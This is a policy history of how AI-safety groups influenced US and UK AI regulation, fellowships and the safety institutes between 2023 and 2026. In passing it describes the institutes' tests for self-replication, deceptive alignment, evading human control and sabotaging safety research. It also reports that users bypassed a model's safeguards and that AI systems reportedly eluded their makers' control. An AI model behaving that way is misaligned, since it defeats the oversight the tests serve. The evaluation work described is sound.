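Under a licensing law, companies would need the government's permission to develop the most advanced AI. Bordelon obtained better evidence on licensing. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people in a network of policy groups. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said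 that the draft was not final and that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. The dates give him some support, since Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND came that month, probably too late to have paid for much of the thinking behind the proposal. Open Philanthropy more likely chose RAND because Matheny and his colleagues already shared its concerns.

The Brennan Center notes that Altman of OpenAI publicly asked Congress for an AI regulator in May. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee, and Paul Scharre, a researcher at another think tank that received Open Philanthropy grants, also argued for it. By the autumn, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley had published a framework that included licences. Alstott's draft came before all of this, which is consistent with the network's ideas having influenced the senators. But Altman's request was far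 more prominent, and the framework might have included licences even without a private memo from RAND.

Critics thought licensing would favor the companies tied to Open Philanthropy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that only a few firms could meet the requirements, so the rule would entrench them. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies, not start-ups. The effect depends on where the law sets its threshold. A high threshold would spare small firms until they tried to compete at the frontier, when it would protect the incumbents. The companies disagreed about licensing, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

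The network changed how some senators talked. After Alstott and others testified in September, Mitt Romney said the hearing had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile commentary in The Daily Beast, reports that Schumer later asked guests at a forum for their "P(Doom)", the safety communities' slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

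The network got the radical licensing plan in front of senators from both parties, but Congress, which passes few technology laws of any kind, did not pass it. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, almost three times as many as in 2022. Lawmakers and lobbyists pointed to the lack of progress on any AI regulation as a sign of the industry's success. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, puts the five largest technology companies' spending on federal lobbying in 2022 at nearly $69 million, about 24 times the cost of the first Horizon class, though the companies also lobbied on many other subjects.

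### What was in the executive order

Biden signed the executive order, which did not need a vote in Congress, on 30 October 2023. It was the longest ever, according to a Brookings finding cited in Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists aims relating to privacy, discrimination, jobs and American leadership as well as safety. The table sets out the order's main parts. The last column is a judgement based on what the administration and others had already proposed.

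| Part of the order | Main contents | Likely origins |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4, safety and security | Reports on the most powerful models, testing standards, biological and nuclear dangers, cybersecurity, labels for AI-made content | Companies' voluntary testing pledges, security officials, RAND and similar groups |
| Section 5, innovation and competition | Visas for specialists, computing power for researchers, help for small firms | Industrial policy and rivalry with China |
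| Section 6, workers | Studies of job losses, principles for employers | Labour policy |
| Section 7, civil rights | Discrimination in courts, benefits, hiring and housing | The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights |
| Sections 8 and 9, consumers and privacy | Health care, schools, personal data | The same blueprint and existing consumer law |
| Sections 10 and 11, government use and diplomacy | Rules for agencies' own AI, work with other countries | Earlier federal policy on AI |

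The executive order addressed catastrophic risk mostly in Section 4, which also covered fake images and ordinary cybersecurity. Loss of control appeared mainly in the definition of "dual-use foundation models", the category subject to the order's strictest reporting rule. The order defined these as large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, public health or safety, and gave three examples of such dangers: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

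Companies developing these models had to report their training runs, the results of their safety tests, and how they protected the finished models from theft. Until officials settled on a better threshold, the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Companies did not have to ask permission, so the rule was much weaker than the licensing Alstott had proposed in April.

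### RAND's part in the order

RAND contributed to the order, but how much is less clear. Bordelon published another article in December 2023, on RAND's role in the order, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz's summary, Politico reported that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4. RAND's spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling colleagues at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which does not rule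 out work by other staff.

Cruz also wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September. This is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed the order, when the drafting must have been well under way, and RAND staff were reportedly helping with it. He may have been recommending to senators what he already expected the White House to do. Cruz is also a partisan critic, and in his letter he treats the order's safety provisions as a plan to control speech.

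Biden would very probably have signed some order on AI without this network. His administration had published its blueprint on rights in 2022 and had persuaded leading companies to let it test their models, and after ChatGPT it was under pressure to do more. The network is most likely to have affected the details of Section 4, above all the reporting rule and the attention to biological weapons, though officials who worried about weapons had their own reasons to want the information companies had to report. The mention of models evading human control is harder to explain without the safety communities, because the administration's earlier work on rights had focused on other dangers. As in Britain, these communities' literature had already made the idea familiar, but no published draft shows who put it in the order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

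### A shortage of experts and the companies' own fellows

Supporters and critics of the network agree that it succeeded partly because Congress had very few people who understood AI. Congressional offices wanted outside fellows well before Horizon existed. Open Philanthropy noted in its original advertisement that each fellow from TechCongress, an older programme, had received seven offers in 2020. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, blames the lack of expertise on the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science. He started TechCongress after having to ask a large technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill when he was a congressional aide.

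Technology companies were filling the same gap. Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, described a new group of AI fellows run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed it over dinner in July 2023 and helped to raise the money. By October its six fellows were at work in the Senate, including in Heinrich's and Rounds's offices, which already had Horizon fellows. The main programmes he covered in 2023 compare as follows:

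| Programme | Fellows | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 15 in the first class, 2 of them in the Senate | Mainly Open Philanthropy |
| AAAS rapid response group | 6, all in the Senate | About 35% from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia; the rest from foundations, non-profits and individuals |
| Congressional Black Caucus Foundation | 2 technology fellows, both in the House | Google and Facebook sponsorship |
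| TechCongress | Nearly 100 since 2016, on all technology subjects | Foundations such as Knight and Ford; at first, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman |

AAAS and the companies defended their arrangement much as Horizon did, saying that funders neither chose nor placed fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to both arrangements as conflicts of interest. The companies' interest is more direct, because a bill can raise or lower their profits, while a donor who fears catastrophe may want rules that cost it money on its own investments. But a sincere donor can also narrow the range of views Congress hears. Horizon also gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch the new group, so the two programmes were not fully separate.

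The fear of displacement comes mainly from researchers who study present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House blueprint, told Bordelon that Congress gives technology so little time that "we get one shot". If he is right, discussing extinction leaves less time for biased lending or hiring software. Hiday replied that analysts could discuss both at once. The executive order is a poor example of displacement, since it devoted whole sections to civil rights, consumers and privacy, partly following the blueprint. His complaint is harder to test in Congress, where legislators passed neither the licensing plan nor a broad law against algorithmic bias. The same gridlock would have stopped many bills even if Horizon had never existed.

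The shortage argument is stronger, but it doesn't settle who should fill the gap. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, pointed out that fellows usually leave within a year or two and take their knowledge with them. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows would like to stay on, but just under a third do. In 2021 he had asked the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress (2021) for a public register of fellows and their expertise. If the register also listed who paid the fellows, voters could judge the conflicts of interest themselves. Zwetsloot agrees that the government needs permanent experts of its own. The companies have also kept seeking influence. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that an industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in June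 2026 to meet technology executives and lobbyists.

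## Who founded and staffed the British and American safety institutes

By early November 2023 both governments had promised to test frontier models for dangers, but few of their officials knew how. They announced most of their senior appointments, so their hiring is better documented than the private meetings that led up to the Bletchley summit.

### From one researcher to 23

When Ian Hogarth became chair of Britain's taskforce in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate in April to advise Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report in September, eight weeks before the Bletchley summit.

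Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. *AI Safety Institute*, a later progress report (Hogarth, 2024), gives a total of 168 years and 23 technical researchers by early 2024. Counting years this way favours recruits from companies like OpenAI, since years spent regulating medicines or investigating discriminatory software probably don't count.

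In October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described persuading leading researchers to join the government as "the hardest challenge" it had faced. It could not match the pay at AI companies, so it tried to "compete on mission".

The people with the skills the British institute needed worked at a few AI companies, in some university groups and at a handful of non-profits that the safety communities' donors had funded. Offering a mission instead of a high salary narrows the pool of candidates further, because someone who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to take a pay cut. Geoffrey Irving, for example, left Google DeepMind for the institute. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explains that he thought safety research was progressing too slowly and that market pressure pushed companies to put speed before caution. He asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the government job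 was the better choice.

AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area also helped with recruitment by telling their contacts to join. Hogarth did not know about this until he visited the area.

### The British appointments by career

The table covers the taskforce's first advisory board and the leaders and researchers the government named between June 2023 and February 2024. Each person appears once, under the main post they held just before joining, as described in the official announcements. The safety communities' row is for institutes that belong to their network or depend on their donors. The table groups people by employer rather than belief because the announcements don't indicate whether anyone is an effective altruist, and a job or a grant doesn't make a person one.

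| Previous post | Advisory board | Leaders and named researchers |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Matt Collins, Anne Keast-Butler, Alex van Someren | None |
| Other government | None | Ollie Ilott |
| Universities | Yoshua Bengio | Yarin Gal, David Krueger, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Chris Summerfield |
| AI companies | None | Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung |
| Safety communities' institutes | Paul Christiano | None |
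| Investment, medicine and other non-profits | Matt Clifford, Helen Stokes-Lampard | Rumman Chowdhury, Ian Hogarth |

Of the 16, only Christiano came from one of the safety communities' institutes. Security officials were the largest group on the board, including Keast-Butler, who ran GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Ilott, the taskforce's director, had led the prime minister's domestic private office.

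Sorting by last job hides some connections, however. Krueger's group at Cambridge worked on AI alignment, and he had received grants from funders linked to effective altruism. Leung came from OpenAI, but she had written an Oxford doctorate on AI governance in 2019, when the university housed both the Future of Humanity Institute and the Governance of AI Program. Irving is best known for "debate", a method of supervising very capable AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. A looser count, which includes everyone who had worked mainly on making very advanced AI safe or on governing it, raises the number to four of the 16. Two of them, Leung and Irving, became the institute's chief technology officer and chief scientist.

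The less senior researchers, who ran the tests, seem to have had closer ties to the communities than the people overseeing them. In September 2023 the taskforce named five organisations where members of its team had worked: Microsoft, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research. The last three are part of the safety communities. The taskforce didn't say how many people had worked at each organisation, so it could have been only one.

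Some early appointees soon left. By February 2024 Krueger had returned to academic work and advocacy. The institute had announced Chowdhury as a research director only the previous October, but by February it had agreed with her to find other ways of working together. She had joined to work on AI's effects on society, and Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, took over that subject.

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff. Its director is Henry de Zoete, the former Downing Street adviser who arranged for British officials to hear the AI companies' warnings in 2023. The other five leaders it lists have backgrounds in investment and government, and at Oxford, DeepMind and OpenAI.

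People have also moved from the institute to these communities. By June 2026, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, Irving had left to co-found Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. His interviewer, Tom Reed, had tested models at the institute before moving to the Centre for the Governance of AI and then to 80,000 Hours. Because staff now move both ways, the institute's current ties to the communities are poor evidence of who influenced ministers in 2023.

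### Tests from outside

The taskforce was too small to design every test itself, so it worked with partner organisations. It had 11 by the end of October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024.

The partners that worked on loss of control came mostly from the safety communities. ARC Evals (now METR), which Christiano had launched, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to make working copies of themselves and keep going when circumstances change or people try to stop them. Apollo Research, a new AI safety organisation, looked for deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones. The taskforce also worked with Redwood Research and with Jeff Alstott's team at RAND, and the Center for AI Safety helped it reach other scientists.

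Other organisations covered other subjects. Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, worked on cyberattacks. Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work, had earlier run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to shape new technology, lent its two founders to develop tests of AI's social effects.

The communities' contribution is clearer from this division of labour than from the table of careers. A government could hire cybersecurity testers from many firms, but ARC Evals was one of very few groups with a working test of whether a model could survive outside its developers' control.

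### What Britain tested

Sunak's government gave the new institute a broad remit. UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release from 2 November 2023, lists risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which it calls the most unlikely. The founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set four priorities for testing:

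- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons
- societal impacts, including bias, manipulation and harm to democracy
- the security of AI systems and their safeguards
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, replicate itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

DSIT also wanted to track whether AI systems could help create more powerful ones. The institute would not act as a regulator, declare any system safe or decide whether a company could release it.

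In February 2024 the institute renamed its fourth area "autonomous systems", which still covered deception, replication and the creation of more powerful AI. By its first anniversary it had evaluated 16 models. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes three main methods. In automated tests, the institute asks a model hundreds of questions to assess its abilities quickly. In red-teaming, specialists in a particular threat work through scenarios with the model. The institute also ran studies, much like medical trials, that measured how much AI improved the performance of novices or computer science students on potentially harmful tasks.

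Tests of autonomy give a model a goal that takes several actions to reach, and testers see how far it gets without help. The result is a rough guide to what the model might manage if it were working against people. These tests provide little evidence of whether a model would ever use that ability. Later work has begun to address that question, including the AI Security Institute's April 2026 report on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

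Early testing depended on delicate agreements with the companies. British officials did not have the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, so they tested through a chat interface. According to TIME, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests, because researchers worried that a company that could see the tests might train its model to pass them. The testers in turn kept classified information out of their questions. For instance, they would ask about a harmless virus and infer from the answers whether the model could help with a dangerous one.

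It is hard to say how much of the institute's work concerns loss of control, because it often keeps its results secret and hasn't published a breakdown of its spending by subject. The best available sign is its website, which lists seven examples of research areas. Three of them (alignment, control and autonomy) deal with AI that acts against its operators' wishes, compared with one of the four priorities in 2023.

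### The American institute

The American institute started later and with far fewer resources. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency known for the science of measurement, housed the institute. In February 2024, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* named Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked in the White House, as its first director. Elham Tabassi, a NIST official, became chief technology officer.

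| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £100 million to start; now £66 million a year | Up to $10 million in 2024 |
| Staff in 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers by May | 20 to 25 people in all that summer |
| Access to models | Companies' promises from June 2023 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024 |
| Main tests | Cyber, chemical and biological misuse; safeguards; social effects; autonomy | Cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers; some work on autonomy |

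TIME put the British budget at about ten times the American one. The £100 million (then $127 million) was a starting sum, not an annual budget, but £66 million a year is still about eight times the American figure at the same exchange rate.

Even the $10 million figure may overstate the American institute's funding. In his talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025), a Stanford political philosopher and former senior adviser to the institute, recalls that Congress never authorised or funded it, and says it ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Senator Schumer had announced "up to" $10 million, which may only have been permission to spend money NIST already had. Stanford paid Reich's salary while he worked at the institute, and he thought one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing.

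Five more leaders joined Kelly and Tabassi in April 2024. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* describes their careers. Under the rule used for Britain, four of the seven came from government, two from universities and one, Christiano, from an institute in the safety communities. The rule again misses a relevant connection, since Reich was on GiveWell's board when it created Open Philanthropy. He describes his feelings about effective altruists as a "love-hate relationship".

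### Christiano's appointment

Christiano was one of seven leaders, and as head of AI safety he would design and run the tests. While leading a team at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, and he already sat on the British advisory board. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) also noted that he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50%.

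A month before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over him. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly made the choice herself.

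The evidence for a revolt is weak. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation", did not say whether they worked at NIST, and named no employee who had threatened to leave. Raimondo did appoint Christiano, as the sources said, but that doesn't confirm their claims about the staff. The headline calls him an effective altruist, while the article says only that he was known for his ties to the movement. He had not yet replied to the reporter.

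There was probably some unease at NIST, which had other reasons for it. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties had criticised the agency for planning research grants connected with the new institute, including a possible one to RAND, without announcing a competition. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that he understood why measurement scientists would be apprehensive about testing for "hypothetical risks", but he considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's executive order had given to NIST.

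The reported objection mixed two concerns, that a person who expects catastrophe might misread the results and that he would choose the wrong things to test. Other scientists can guard against the first by repeating the tests, but that doesn't help with the second. The published description of his job should have eased the second concern somewhat, since it focuses on capabilities "of national security concern" and doesn't mention loss of control.

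The American tests stayed fairly close to that description. Reich says the companies' promises to the White House covered weapons and cyberattacks, "as well as autonomous replication and other things". When the two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude, they found it better at software engineering tasks that might speed up AI research than any earlier model they had tried. They also found that users could routinely get around its safeguards.

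### Founders or recruits

Most of these people joined too late to have caused the decisions that created their jobs. When British ministers announced the taskforce in April 2023, Rajkumar was the only one of its named researchers already in the department. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls him a leading figure behind the summit, and Hogarth credited him with having "materially influenced" much of the government's investment in AI safety. If any researcher helped bring about the British institute, it was probably Rajkumar. The official announcements describe him as a doctoral student and mention no tie to the safety communities, but they would be unlikely to mention personal connections.

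The staff could have had more influence on the decision to make the taskforce permanent, since they were already in place and became the core of the new institute. Hogarth later wrote that the institute was created because the team had shown what it could do, including in its demonstrations at Bletchley. But Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before delegates saw those demonstrations. The team's rapid growth may still have encouraged him.

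Christiano joined the American institute five months after Harris announced it, so he can't have been a founder. Ben Buchanan, who came to the White House from CSET, is a more likely link between the communities' money and the institute's creation. Reich calls him one of the chief architects of the executive order whose tasks the institute took on.

Both institutes would almost certainly have tested for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons even with different staff. Three of the seven members of Britain's first advisory board were security officials, and the executive order had assigned such work before the American institute had any staff. The British institute would also have tested for social harms, which remained one of its subjects after Chowdhury left.

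It is less certain what other staff would have done about loss of control. British ministers had named it publicly, so the staff would have had to do something, but they could have commissioned a literature review and left testing for later. If they had wanted real tests, they would probably have had to go to ARC Evals or Apollo anyway. Other staff would therefore most likely have run fewer tests of autonomy, and run them later.

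Irving's case suggests how much one senior recruit could change. When he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would do, since the institute already had people running evaluations. Someone asked what he thought he should do, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, which are structured arguments that a given system is safe enough to use. The institute might well not have started that work without him. But its growing interest in autonomy also has a simpler explanation, which is that AI models had begun to carry out long tasks on their own.

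Reich's account makes it harder to separate what the communities wanted from what security officials wanted. He believes that people in AI safety deliberately recast existential risk as "catastrophic risk" around 2015 or 2016, and later showed officials how AI might help someone make a biological weapon because talk of extinction and paperclips had not interested them. "And it worked," he says. If he is right, some of the tests that seem to have come from the security services came partly from the safety communities. But Reich can't name anyone who carried out this strategy, and governments were worried about biological weapons long before language models existed.

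## What happened when governments changed and the communities stayed

Britain and the United States have both changed leaders since the Bletchley summit. Keir Starmer's Labour Party beat Rishi Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and by July 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer. The safety communities in both countries remained and grew. If a large, well-funded community were enough to keep a government worried about losing control of AI, both governments should have become more worried after 2023.

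### Washington drops the word "safety"

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the American AI Safety Institute then looked likely to close. In February, Fortune (2025) reported fears of layoffs there. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the magazine that closing the institute would do nothing to make American companies more competitive.

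The Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes the change as a move from "safety" toward "innovation". The administration's AI Action Plan that July still recommended government research on controlling AI systems.

The center then struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and removed him within days. SAN reports that he was removed because of his ties to Anthropic. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, according to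 The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026), and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head.

By October the center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center has stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking why in August, and by then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money. Two former officials said the center's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more attention and money.

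In Britain, UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release from July 2026, announced that the AI Security Institute would also move closer to the country's leader. The two bodies now have little else in common:

| Late 2026 | AI Security Institute (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Henry de Zoete | Arvind Raman (acting), who also runs NIST |
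| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Place in government | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
| Publication | Continues | Stopped |

The American center still evaluates advanced models and works on technical standards. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, published DualChem, a benchmark from its partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says the benchmark should help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. Those risks concern misuse, and without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the center still tests models for the ability to escape human control.

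### A model gets the White House's attention

The administration began to worry about AI in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had rarely dealt with AI policy, but she was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. David Sacks, the adviser most hostile to the safety communities, had already left for an advisory council. In May, American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety in Beijing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

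The think tanks and fellowships that effective altruist donors fund had been in Washington throughout, but for more than a year they had not stopped the administration from moving away from safety. Then a single model changed the administration's mood within weeks. Bessent was worried about attacks on banks, not about an AI system acting against its makers. The episode is therefore good evidence that alarming new abilities can move a reluctant government, but weaker evidence that they make it fear losing control of AI.

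### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The mood changed again in September 2026, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and others in the industry warned about catastrophic risks and several prominent figures called for slower development. On 14 September Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. As Scribner reports, Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, traced the push for AI safety to an ideology he called "pretty dystopian", and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission.

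Later that month, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's supporters to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist.

Officials had practical reasons to attack effective altruism. The administration wanted to avoid regulation that might help China or lower AI companies' share prices. Forlini argues that the attacks were a way to discredit a much broader public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. The movement is small, about 70% of its members lean left, and its best-known donor had gone to prison for fraud. A politician looking for an enemy has good reason to pick one that is unpopular and easy to caricature, so the attacks are poor evidence that effective altruists were powerful in 2026.

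They are better evidence that association with the movement had become politically damaging, and that it could hurt people outside the movement too. If SAN is right about Burns, the government lost a director who understood frontier models, and it lost him because of where he had worked. An official who shares the communities' concern now has a reason to avoid their experts, or at least not to be seen with them. Members also have more reason to follow the old advice not to mention their ties.

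The president's position was less consistent than his remarks to Huang suggest. The same month, after reports that AI systems had eluded their makers' control, he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that on 29 September technology companies signed an accord and Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Nick Bostrom had used that term for the danger. A four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton now coordinates federal policy, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). Trump has also asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

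### Bills in Congress

Congress did not follow the president. The clearest bill on loss of control is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. The two had proposed licensing AI companies in 2023. Their bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department, and it lists loss of control among the dangers to be assessed. Congress has not passed it, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

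Blumenthal's office once had a Horizon fellow, so the safety communities may have influenced his thinking. That explanation fits Hawley less well, because he is a conservative ally of the president and has kept pressing the issue while the administration attacks effective altruists. His case suggests that by 2025 concern about losing control of AI no longer depended on liking the people who first raised it.

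Pressure on Congress grew in the autumn. On the day Trump spoke to Huang, Hale (2026) reported in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* that American lawmakers wanted limits on AI before the midterm elections. Democrats then won those elections by a large margin. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) estimated that the party could end up with as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. He thought strong AI legislation was now much more likely, though he did not think AI had decided most people's votes. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expected the winners to split over AI because they had agreed on little about it during the campaign.

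The safety communities stayed active in politics while the White House was hostile. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described heavy spending by safety groups before the vote. Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centers, won all six races in which it spent money. The spending may not explain those wins, because a committee can choose races its candidates are likely to win anyway, and data centers were unpopular in their own right in 2026.

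### Britain keeps its institute

Labour came to power in 2024 with a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models, but Starmer's government never made them law. In February 2025, days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

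Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes within about four months of each other, with very different results. The British institute kept its funding and staff, and much of its research still concerns AI that acts against its operators' wishes. The change hurt researchers who study bias more than those who study loss of control.

Burnham's first steps on AI were mostly about growth. In the July 2026 press release, he promised "a new industrial revolution" and announced a taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, to spread AI through public services. The release had one sentence on the AI Security Institute, about its move, and did not mention loss of control.

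Four months later he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
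- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants other countries to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

### Who pressed Burnham

The most visible campaigners wanted much more than this. ControlAI, a London non-profit, has spent several years meeting MPs and peers one by one to argue for a ban on superintelligence. By the end of 2025, more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Jaan Tallinn is among its funders, which ties it to the safety communities. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers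 want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

Burnham explained what had changed his mind, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, conversations with other leaders, and talks with the leading AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. He did not list the campaign for a ban among his reasons.

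In a letter dated the day before the hearing, the institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

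A recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, also helped. Burnham thought AI tools had made the attack possible. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

Liam Byrne, the MP who raised the subject at the hearing, thought Burnham's principles echoed a report on AI safety that his committee had published two weeks earlier. The report could plausibly have influenced the principles, since the two sets of ideas are close, but as the committee's chair Byrne had reason to overestimate its influence.

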